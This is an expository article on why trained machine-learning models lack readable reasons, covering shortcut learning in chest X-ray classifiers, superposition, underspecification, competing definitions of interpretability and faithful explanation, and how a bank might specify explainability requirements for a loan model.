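# Lack of explainability in machine learning as an obstacle to debugging and adoption

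## Why a trained model comes without readable reasons

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To build a program that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays, engineers collect X-rays with known diagnoses instead of writing down what pneumonia looks like. A computer then adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until its outputs closely match those diagnoses. The result is a model, a function that uses these parameters to turn an input into a prediction, a text or an action.

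Often not even the people who built a model can say why it gave a particular output. Researchers discuss this problem using the terms interpretability and explainability, whose meanings they dispute. A model whose workings people cannot follow is called opaque, or a black box. This opacity starts with the way models are trained. It makes debugging harder, because engineers have trouble fixing a model when they cannot tell what went wrong. It may also hinder adoption, since doctors, loan officers and regulators have to decide whether to rely on outputs that come without reasons.

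### Written programs and trained models

Suppose a programmer writes the pneumonia detector by hand. The code has a variable with a name like "cloudy lung area", a threshold for it, and a comment citing the medical guideline behind the threshold. The version history shows who last changed the threshold and why. If the program flags a healthy patient, an engineer can find the line responsible, work out what its author meant, and judge whether the idea was bad or the code implemented it incorrectly.

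A trained model has nothing like this inside it. Its makers' intentions reach it only through the data they collect, the loss they choose and the form they give the model. The loss is a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The form is the kind of function the parameters can express: a weighted sum of a few measurements, say, or a neural network, which passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Nobody sets the parameters by hand. Training looks for the values θ that make the average loss over n examples small:

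L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is an input such as an X-ray, yᵢ is the correct answer for it, f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's output, and ℓ is the loss on that example.

For a neural network, the search proceeds in small steps. The computer starts from random parameters, or from those of an earlier model, and runs a batch of examples through the network. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Engineers could in principle log every shift, but the log would show only that each change lowered the loss on a particular batch of examples, which doesn't amount to a reason.

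The training loss has no term for why an output is right, so training can produce any rule with a low average loss. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) traces the demand for interpretation to this gap between what training minimises and what people want in practice. In its example, a hiring algorithm should serve productivity, ethics and legality together, but engineers typically have no way to optimise ethics or legality directly. They optimise what they can measure and hope that the model also meets the other goals.

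### A worked example: the hospital tag

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 X-rays, half come from sick patients. A real lesion sign appears in 80% of the sick patients and 20% of the well ones. A hospital tag, a small metal marker unrelated to the lungs, appears in 95% of the sick and 5% of the well, perhaps because one ward uses the tag and also receives the sickest patients. Within each group, the sign and the tag occur independently of each other.

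Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine these two clues. Seeing the lesion sign multiplies the odds of disease by 0.80/0.20 = 4, and not seeing it divides them by 4. Seeing the tag multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and not seeing it divides them by 19. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the ideal model is a weighted sum, with weights of ln 4 = 1.39 for the sign and ln 19 = 2.94 for the tag. The model adds each weight if the clue is present, subtracts it if the clue is absent, and outputs "sick" if the total is positive.

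| Lesion sign | Hospital tag | Sick patients | Well patients | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 380 | 5 | +4.33 | sick |
| no | yes | 95 | 20 | +1.56 | sick |
| yes | no | 20 | 95 | −1.56 | well |
| no | no | 5 | 380 | −4.33 | well |

The model's answer matches the tag in every row because the tag's 2.94 is larger than the lesion sign's 1.39. The lesion sign can raise or lower the model's confidence but can't change its answer. At this hospital the model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, but at a hospital where the tag appears at random, it would be right half the time. A model that used only the lesion sign would be right 80% of the time at both hospitals.

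Training worked as designed, by minimizing the loss. The usual loss for such problems is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Using the lesion sign alone gives an average loss of 0.50, the tag alone 0.20, and both together 0.16, so any training procedure that works properly will come to rely on the tag. At the new hospital, the same model's loss rises to 1.16, which is worse than the 0.69 from answering "fifty-fifty" for everyone, because the model now gives high probabilities to wrong answers.

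A feature like this tag, which correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, is called a spurious signal or a shortcut. The fault is easy to see in this toy model because the model consists of two named numbers, and a reader can spot the problem in "hospital tag: 2.94". An image network takes pixels as input and has no number labeled "hospital tag", so a preference for the tag would come from the combined effect of millions of parameters.

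### Spurious signals in real X-ray models

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept all the images from the third system, in Indiana, for testing. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. They scored models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen well one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on both sites reached 0.931 on new images from those sites and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861 on the combined images from the two training sites.

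A network trained specifically to tell the hospitals apart named the right one for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. It detected a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the site without it.

The fact that a network can recognise a hospital does not prove that the pneumonia model did, but an experiment by Zech and colleagues gives better evidence. They built five training groups of 20,000 patients, all with the same overall rate of pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had equal rates, AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. So the more the hospital revealed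 about the diagnosis, the better the model did on images from the training hospitals and the worse it did on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because they include only 39 pneumonia cases, but the results from the training hospitals alone show that the model benefited from information about where an image came from.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), an essay that collects such cases, concludes that the model got its score "without learning much about pneumonia at all". That may be too strong, because the jointly trained network still scored 0.805 and 0.733 within the individual hospitals, where knowing the site can't help. But some of that performance may come from subtler shortcuts. Zech and colleagues found that a network could separate Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency scans without error, and that the two groups had different rates of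 pneumonia. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were archived with inverted colours, which the team noticed only when they went through images by hand.

Spurious signals occur across medical imaging. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists pen marks around skin lesions, the position of the patient in COVID-19 scans, and chest drains in images of collapsed lungs. Because a drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, a model that relies on drains identifies patients whom doctors have already diagnosed, and it could do so at any hospital that uses the usual treatment. Zech and colleagues point out that in an emergency department such a model might miss the patients who need it.

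The early COVID-19 detectors came near the worst case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models like those in recent publications, taking positive images from one collection and negative images from another. In the terms of the worked example, every quirk of the first collection was a tag present in 100% of the sick and 0% of the well, and the ideal weight for such a tag is infinite. The rebuilt models lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the loss, but the gap was the same for simpler models and when the positive test images were limited to those in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

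They also found that testing at a new hospital may not expose every shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the machine took the image in both datasets. If one sex has more COVID-19 cases everywhere, a model that relies on sex will keep part of its score at every hospital. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* describes how a high score typically falls once the shortcut is gone, but this shortcut would still be present at the new hospital.

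Newer models show signs of the same problem. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found patterns consistent with reliance on drains and scanner noise in a network trained on medical images and text. The evidence is weaker than in the older cases. For collapsed lungs, the AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than the 0.940 and 0.770 they cite for an earlier network. Some of the drain labels were also wrong. Three of the five images they inspected by eye were labelled "no drain" but contained one.

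Engineers can sometimes train a shortcut away. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, used a heart-failure dataset skewed towards patients over 63, on which standard training produced an AUC of 0.66. Adapting a network trained earlier on another task raised the AUC to 0.84, but the researchers already knew that age was the signal to worry about. Collecting more images does not always solve the problem either, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which names shortcut learning as one major reason a review a year into the pandemic found no clinically viable imaging models for COVID-19. An engineer who does not know which signal is at fault would want to look inside the model to find it.

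### Why seeing the parameters does not help

A trained network's parameters are numbers in a file, and anyone with the file can print them all, but there are too many to read in practice. The network that Zech and colleagues used has 6,963,081. At one per second, reading them would take eighty days, and reading the 340 million in the large version of the language model BERT would take almost eleven years. Medical guidelines ask for every variable and coefficient to be reported, and Zech and colleagues call this transparency "fundamentally incompatible with deep learning". They add that methods for finding which parts of an image drove an output, such as heatmaps, remain inexact.

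The number of parameters in a network would matter less if each one had a meaning of its own, but they don't because of how the network computes. Each of its units, or neurons, multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple further step, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The intermediate numbers this produces for a given input are called activations. Some neurons have a high activation for a single concept, as a neuron for "metal token" or "cloudy lung" would, but many respond to a mixture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

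In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed how such mixtures can arise in networks that work well. They trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions, or two numbers. When all five features were present most of the time, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

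Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active, a reading along its neighbour's direction also shows about 0.31 of it (the cosine of 72 degrees). The corners further off give −0.81, which the network can remove by replacing negative values with zero. The remaining leakage is the drawback of fitting more features into the same space, but it does little harm if features are rare, because two neighbours seldom occur together. Larger networks can fit in many more extra features, since a space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to each other but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Elhage and colleagues call this packing "superposition".

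An engineer who inspects neurons one at a time is therefore looking along the wrong axes. When a network has more features than neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out a separate neuron for each feature, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes. A larger network does not guarantee this separation either. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, reports a mathematical result that random starting values can produce neurons that mix features even when there are more than enough neurons. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to large models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones.

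Even if every neuron had a label, the parameters would fail to explain the model, because different parameters can fit the training data equally well. If the lesion and the tag always appeared together in the training data, a weighted sum of the two would depend only on the total of their weights. Giving 4 to the lesion and 0 to the tag would produce the same outputs on every training image as 0 and 4, or 2 and 2. These models have the same loss, so which one training produces depends on an accident such as the starting values. In the worked example, the tag was the better clue, so a perfect optimiser would always choose it. Here, a sound model that relies only on the lesion scores just as well, and training may or may not produce it.

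D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this condition in machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that were not used in training. Their simplest case is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the duration of infection D. Early in an outbreak, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. Pairs of values that fit the early weeks identically predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

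The same thing happens in full-sized networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with the same data, loss, architecture and code. The models differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting values and other chance elements of training. On the standard test, they got about 75.9% of images right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the standard test barely predicted how well it would do on the pixelated images. Two models disagreed, on average, on 16% of the standard test images and on about half of a set of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings.

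Such differences can affect people. Ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, again alike except for random starting values, varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on images from familiar ones. The accuracy of ten versions of a skin classifier varied more within certain skin types than overall, though D'Amour and colleagues treat that result as exploratory and attribute part of it to small samples. They also measured how closely BERT models' judgements of similarity between sentences correlated with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 among models of nearly equal accuracy, so some relied on the stereotype much more than others, though nobody had specified how much they should.

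Documenting everything around a model, including its data sources, loss function and architecture, would not explain why one of the 50 image classifiers coped better with pixelated images than the others. All 50 would have had identical documentation, so the reason lies only in that model's parameters. But if many models share the same score, some of them may rely on the right signals, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that engineers can steer towards those models without giving up accuracy.

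### Secrecy, lack of skill and mismatch of scale

The opacity described so far is that of the trained network itself, but people who complain of a black box often mean something else. In *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, Burrell distinguishes three kinds of opacity in systems such as spam filters, credit scoring and fraud detection.

One kind of opacity is secrecy, where a company or a state keeps a model's workings to itself. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, reports using logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the one in the worked example, and cites interpretability as a motive. That form is readable, but this doesn't help a borrower who never sees the weights. Another kind is lack of technical skill. Most people cannot read code, including nearly all the judges, doctors and loan officers whose work it affects.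 The third kind comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates. Optimisation over millions of parameters does not proceed in steps that a person can follow, so even a trained expert with full access to the model cannot find the reasons for its output.

These kinds of opacity have different remedies. Disclosure rules and outside audits address secrecy, while teaching, or an interpreter who knows both fields, addresses lack of skill. Neither approach does much about the mismatch of scale, and a law that forced the publication of every parameter would not help the engineer described earlier. In practice, the problems often occur together. A hospital that buys an X-ray network from a vendor may face a secret model, a staff without machine-learning training and seven million parameters. It can remove the first two obstacles and still not know why the model flagged a patient.

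Models other than neural networks can also be too large for a person to follow. Lipton argues that a weighted sum with very many terms, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Simple forms usually help, though. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* that scientists find the features learned by simple models relatively easy to interpret, but that such models can capture only relatively simple relations.

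### How sharp the contrast really is

The contrast with written programs needs some softening. Large software is hard to follow as well. A banking system or an operating system may run to millions of lines by authors who have long since left, with comments that were true ten years ago, and no living person understands the whole of it. Engineers are regularly surprised by what such systems do. If the test is whether somebody can hold the entire thing in mind, much written software fails along with the neural network. (So does the human brain, for that matter: people give reasons for their decisions without being able to describe how their brains reached them.)

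Written software is easier to understand than a trained network as a whole only by degree, but the difference is close to one of kind for their parts, because software can be understood piece by piece. An engineer who has never seen most of the code can stop the program at the moment of failure, look at the values of a few named variables and trace back to the instruction that set them. The names may mislead, but somebody chose them to mean something, and she can check whether they are accurate. When she changes the line, she usually has a fair idea of what else will change. In a network with superposition, the individual pieces lack meaning, and changing one parameter affects every concept that shares it.

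A second qualification is that trained networks contain some recognizable structure. Elhage and colleagues cite the finding that when a network represents words as lists of numbers, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". This suggests directions for royalty and gender. Many image networks also contain similar neurons that detect curves. For language models the evidence is mixed. Elhage and colleagues found that neurons with a single clear meaning were rare, while the 2024 survey cites experiments in which the middle layers included dedicated neurons for high-level features and the early layers mostly held features in superposition. These findings are compatible if concepts are present but seldom represented by one neuron each. Researchers have since built tools that search the activations for these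 concepts.

Language models may be easier to understand than other networks because they train on text that people wrote using human concepts, and those concepts are useful for predicting the text. Pixels and protein sequences are not organized by human concepts in this way. Elhage and colleagues therefore do not define a feature as something that humans understand, since a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. Even a complete list of the concepts in a model would not explain why it made a particular decision. The COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues studied probably detected real changes in the lungs, but they also detected the markers at the edge of the image, and a doctor would need to know which of the two determined the result for her patient.

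## Stating which kind of explanation is needed

When a doctor asks whether a model's result depended on the lungs or on the markers at the edge of an X-ray, an engineer knows what to look for. A contract that says only "the model shall be explainable" gives the engineer much less guidance. Suppose a bank includes this requirement when it orders a model to predict which loan applicants will default. One vendor might offer a scorecard of eight numbers, another a neural network with a chart for each decision, and a third a paragraph of fluent English for every refusal. Each could cite researchers who would call its product explainable, and the bank would have no test for rejecting any of them.

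A usable explainability requirement specifies who needs to know what, which kind of explanation would give them that information, and how to check that the explanation is true.

### How researchers use the two words

Some researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, including Miller (2017) in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Others treat the terms almost as opposites. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for readable models, says that interpretable machine learning builds models people can understand as they stand, while explainable machine learning explains, after the fact, models people can't understand. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, adopt her distinction for convenience and note that many authors don't distinguish the terms.

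The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" can also describe degrees. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines explainability as the extent to which a system can clarify the causes of its outputs, and interpretability as the extent to which a particular person understands and can use that information, so the same system can be more interpretable to one user than to another. *Interpretability and Unification* (Erasmus and Brunet, 2022) defends a much more generous view of explainability, that neural networks are explainable however complex they are, because making an explanation more complex does not make what it explains any less explainable.

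Whether an X-ray network that comes with heatmaps counts as explainable depends on the definition. Rudin would call it explainable but not interpretable. For Tomsett and colleagues, the answer may differ between the radiologist and the patient, and Erasmus and Brunet could call the network explainable even without the heatmaps. People who disagree about whether it is explainable may agree on every fact about it. Lipton therefore wants any claim about interpretability to specify a definition. Anyone who offers an explanation after the fact should also state its objective and show evidence that it meets that objective.

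### Seeing how a model works and getting an account of it

Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from a trained model.

The strictest form of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. The two-weight X-ray model, with its lesion sign and hospital tag, easily qualifies. What counts as reasonable is a matter of opinion, but Lipton expects people to differ by only a few orders of magnitude because human patience is limited. Decision trees complicate the idea because a doctor could follow any one prediction without taking in the whole tree. A tree twelve yes-or-no questions deep can have 4,096 end points, but each patient passes through only twelve questions.

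A weaker form, decomposability, requires that each input, parameter and calculation have a meaning someone can state. For example, a branch of a decision tree might cover all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs does not meet this requirement. Even the weight on a clearly named input can mislead. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may raise or lower the predicted risk of flu depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity, because without them vaccination can stand in for frailty.

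Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, while nobody can guarantee in advance that deep learning methods will work on a new problem. A proof of convergence helps someone who has to retrain a model automatically on new data, but it would not reveal that the solution relies on a hospital tag. The two-weight model is transparent in all of these ways and still fails where the tag appears at random. Transparency lets readers find the fault if they look and know that the tag has nothing to do with lungs.

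Post hoc explanations take several forms, and Lipton describes four common ones:

- **Text.** A separate model writes sentences about the first model's decisions. One such system learned from explanations that human players had given, so its sentences may sound right without describing how the program chose its moves.
- **Visualisation.** Researchers can alter an image step by step to increase the activation of chosen neurons. In one image network, dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the training images included so many animals.
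- **Local explanation.** This covers a single decision. A saliency map marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the output, and another method fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around the one case. Changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.
- **Similar examples.** The computer finds the training cases whose activations are closest to those of the present case, much as a doctor might support a treatment by citing earlier patients.

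These methods leave the model as it is, so they cost no accuracy.

Mechanistic interpretability falls between Lipton's two categories, which he says are not absolute. Its practitioners start from a finished opaque network, as post hoc methods do, but they aim for transparency. They try to reverse-engineer the computation by working out which activations represent which concepts and how the parameters combine them into an output. Such claims need matching evidence, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists common gaps between claims and evidence. Researchers often train a probe, a small model that reads a concept off the activations. If the probe succeeds, the concept is present, but the network may not use it. Similarly, the X-ray network that could identify the hospital didn't settle whether the pneumonia model used that information. To settle such a question,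 an engineer has to change the activations that carry the concept and see whether the output changes.

### Faithful accounts and plausible ones

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the output. An explanation can have either property without the other. In the worst case they describe, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. The judge takes the explanation for the model's reasoning and gives it legal weight.

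An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful, that is, without correctly describing what drove the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text to explain a model's output. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though none of the highlights shows what drove the output. People's ratings of explanations don't measure faithfulness either, because anyone who could recognise the faithful explanation would already understand the model.

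Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind these tests. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method must be unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. The second is that a model treats similar inputs alike only when its reasoning is similar, so an explanation should change little when a slight edit leaves the output unchanged. The third, which heatmaps rely on, is that some parts of an input matter more than others and contribute independently, so a tester can erase the highest-ranked parts and check whether the decision changes.

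Each assumption can fail. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that two networks can produce identical outputs through different internal computations. Independence fails if a model flags a patient whenever it detects either a chest drain or a metal token. In a patient with both, erasing only one doesn't remove the flag, because the other is enough to trigger it.

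Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail a strict test somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They want researchers to measure instead how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input. They would apply the same standard to models that are supposedly readable by design. Some researchers had treated attention weights, which a language network uses to combine information from different words, as a built-in explanation, until later experiments cast doubt on that. There is still no standard measure. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

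### Answering the question that a person asked

A faithful explanation may still be useless to the person who receives it. A complete list of a network's calculations, for example, is faithful but doesn't tell anyone what they want to know. Miller reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and found that people rarely want a complete list of causes.

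People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and Miller calls the alternative they have in mind the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either choice equally well. Miller's other example is a program that classifies pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why it labelled a picture as a spider rather than a beetle, it is enough to say that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Bees and flies both have six legs, so explaining why it chose bee rather than fly requires mentioning the stinger or the four wings.

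Contrasts also come in several types. An applicant refused a loan may want to know why the bank refused her rather than approving her, why it refused her but approved her colleague, or why it refused her this year after approving her last year. These questions can have different answers even though they concern the same refusal.

People also pick one or two causes from many when they explain something. They prefer causes to statistics, so "most people like you default" satisfies few of them. Miller adds that explanation is social, in that a good explainer considers what the listener already believes. Most of this evidence comes from people explaining things to people, and it is an inference that they want the same from software. Miller does cite some direct support from user studies in which people often asked software "why not" questions.

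An explanation that selects only some of the causes can mislead, and Miller's account only partly addresses this risk. If a COVID-19 network responds both to changes in the lungs and to markers at the edge of the image, an explanation that mentions only the lungs is true but incomplete, and would badly mislead a doctor. Miller even allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better when the aim is to win a person's trust or get them to act. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge is a good reason to reject that trade-off whenever someone has to decide whether to rely on the output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue in itself.

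The choice of foil depends on who is asking, so Tomsett and colleagues ask to whom a model is interpretable rather than whether it is interpretable. They distinguish six roles. In lending, these are the people who build the model, the staff who enter the data and receive the output, the senior employees who set the rule for acting on it, the applicant, the earlier customers whose records were used in training, and the authorities that examine the lender. One person can hold several roles, and people in different roles can have conflicting aims. For example, an applicant wants to learn how to lower her risk score, while the lender may worry that she will game it.

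### Predicting what the model will do next

By one definition, an explanation is good if someone who has read it can predict what the model will do on changed inputs, whether or not they like the explanation. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability, and *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduces a measure of it for language models. In the paper's simplest example, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins as well. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though "no" is the right answer.

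To score an explanation, Chen and colleagues collect a set of changed inputs and keep only those for which the explanation implies an output. Call this set C*. For each input x′ in it, h(x′) is the output that a person predicts and o(x′) is the output that the model gives. Then

precision = (number of x′ in C* with h(x′) = o(x′)) / (size of C*)

Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant and the explanation is that she has used more than 30% of her credit limit. A tester writes ten altered applications, and the explanation implies what the model will decide for eight of them. If the model behaves as predicted on six of the eight, precision is 0.75. The tester could raise precision by making the eight applications nearly identical, so Chen and colleagues also measure generality, which is one minus the average similarity between pairs of those applications.

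They applied the method to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On yes-or-no questions that required multi-step reasoning, precision was about 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. To check the method, they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Explanations written before the answer were not much better than those written after it. Most importantly for a buyer, precision did not correlate with plausibility, so training models to write explanations that people approve of may not make the explanations more informative.

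Those models are old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. The measurement also depends on annotators' judgement. For example, they disagreed about whether a model's explanation that a monkey would not outlive a human, because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80, implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Agreement was moderate on the yes-or-no questions and only fair on a task about which of two replies people prefer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase version of the test to see whether people predict better after seeing the explanation.

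Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a human has to make the predictions. Raw parameters are perfectly faithful on this view because a computer can use them to reproduce every output, but they aren't simulatable because no human can do the same. The imaginary system that highlights commas would do badly on simulatability, since random highlights don't help a reader predict the effect of editing a highlighted word. False explanations can still pass if the tester chooses the inputs carelessly. For example, the bank's model might refuse people by postcode while the explanation cites their income. If every altered application keeps the usual link between postcode and income, readers will predict the model's decisions well from the false explanation. To catch this, the tester has to include poor applicants from rich postcodes and rich applicants from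 poor ones.

### When an explanation is needed and how to grade it

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms that people understand. In a contract, this definition would be little better than the word "explainable". Their account of when explanations are needed is more useful. They see no need for one where mistakes have no significant consequences, or where the problem is well studied and the system has been thoroughly tested in real use. They give postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples of systems that work without explanations.

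They argue that the need arises when people have specified the problem incompletely, so that something that matters is missing from the calculation altogether. Uncertainty is different, because engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is and plan for it. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. A bank may want a fair model without being able to write down everything that fairness rules out. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol levels without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. The hospital tag is another example, since the training loss did not account for any other hospital.

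Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, for example doctors who make diagnoses with the system's help. A demanding baseline is the help those users would have got from explanations written by other people. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simpler task. In an example from Marcinkevičs and Vogt, workers recruited online used explanations of several text classifiers' outputs to choose the best classifier. Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy for quality instead of people. In Marcinkevičs and Vogt's example, researchers masked the parts of handwritten digits that an attribution method had ranked as important and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell.

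The less demanding levels depend on the more demanding ones. A vendor who promises "no more than ten rules" is offering a formal stand-in, which is meaningful only if somebody has shown that people can use ten such rules for the task. The test by Chen and colleagues is human-grounded, so a high score would not prove that loan officers make better decisions.

### Krishnan's objection

The philosopher Maya Krishnan thinks much of this effort starts from the wrong problem. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, she holds that "interpretability" and related concepts are neither intuitively clear nor ready for technical use, and that people want them mostly as a means to other goals, such as fairness or privacy. If so, it would be better to state those goals and consider every way of reaching them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025)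 quotes her as writing that the focus on interpretability "artificially constrains the solution space" by treating one possible solution as the problem.

Her complaint about meaning is right about the general words, which authors use in at least three incompatible ways, but less convincing about the narrower terms. A tester can calculate precision from a list of predictions and outputs, and can time a loan officer working through a scorecard by hand. Faithfulness falls between the general and narrower terms because its definition refers to a model's reasoning process, and researchers have no agreed way to compare two such processes.

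The claim that people can pursue their goals directly is also often correct. A hospital that wants a model to work elsewhere can test it there, which is largely how the X-ray studies exposed the shortcuts. A bank can compare approval rates between groups without examining the model's internals. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* takes a similarly practical view of medicine, treating opacity as a problem insofar as it may stop models from generalising or stop clinicians and machines from making good decisions together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* accepts that researchers should compare interpretability with alternative methods in every application that matters for safety.

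But people can pursue a goal directly only if they can state it well enough to measure it, and Doshi-Velez and Kim say explanation is needed exactly when they can't. The researchers who trained age out of a heart-failure model already knew that age was the problem. A bank that compares approval rates by sex and ethnicity will not notice a disadvantage for a group it never thought to check. Direct tests can also give the same score to models that will behave differently later, like the 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues more generally that success on a stand-in task supports strong conclusions only if it rules out other internal workings that would pass that task but fail the real one.

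This reply has limits, because looking inside the model is only one way to discover an unknown problem. The team that found the inverted colours in the emergency scans went through the images by hand. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field with cases in which analysing networks led to better ones, such as the discovery of register tokens, which improved image models. But it also counts informal analysis and intuition as interpretability work, and such a broad definition makes the field's successes harder to compare with anything else.

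Sometimes the explanation is the goal. A scientist who trains a model to learn how a disease develops gains little from accurate predictions alone, and an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs a reason she can dispute. So Krishnan's argument works better as advice on drafting than as a case for dropping explanations. The buyer should write down the goal first, then ask for an explanation if direct testing cannot achieve it or if somebody needs the reason itself.

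### One loan model, four people who ask

The bank can now replace its single sentence with several. The table follows the loan scenario of Tomsett and colleagues, with four people who have different questions about the same model.

| Who asks | What they ask | Which sense answers it | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Why did errors rise for self-employed applicants after the last retraining? | A decomposable model or a mechanistic account. It must be faithful, and only specialists need to follow it. | Change the suspected input or activation and see whether the errors move as predicted. Repair the fault and test on new self-employed applicants. |
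| Loan officer | Should I follow this recommendation or overrule it? | A short local explanation that cites facts she can verify in the file. | Have officers decide past cases with and without the explanation, and count both the bad recommendations they follow and the good ones they overrule. |
| Refused applicant | Why did the bank refuse me rather than approve me, and what would change that? | A contrastive explanation that states which change to the input would have led to approval. | Make that change in the application and run the same version of the model again. |
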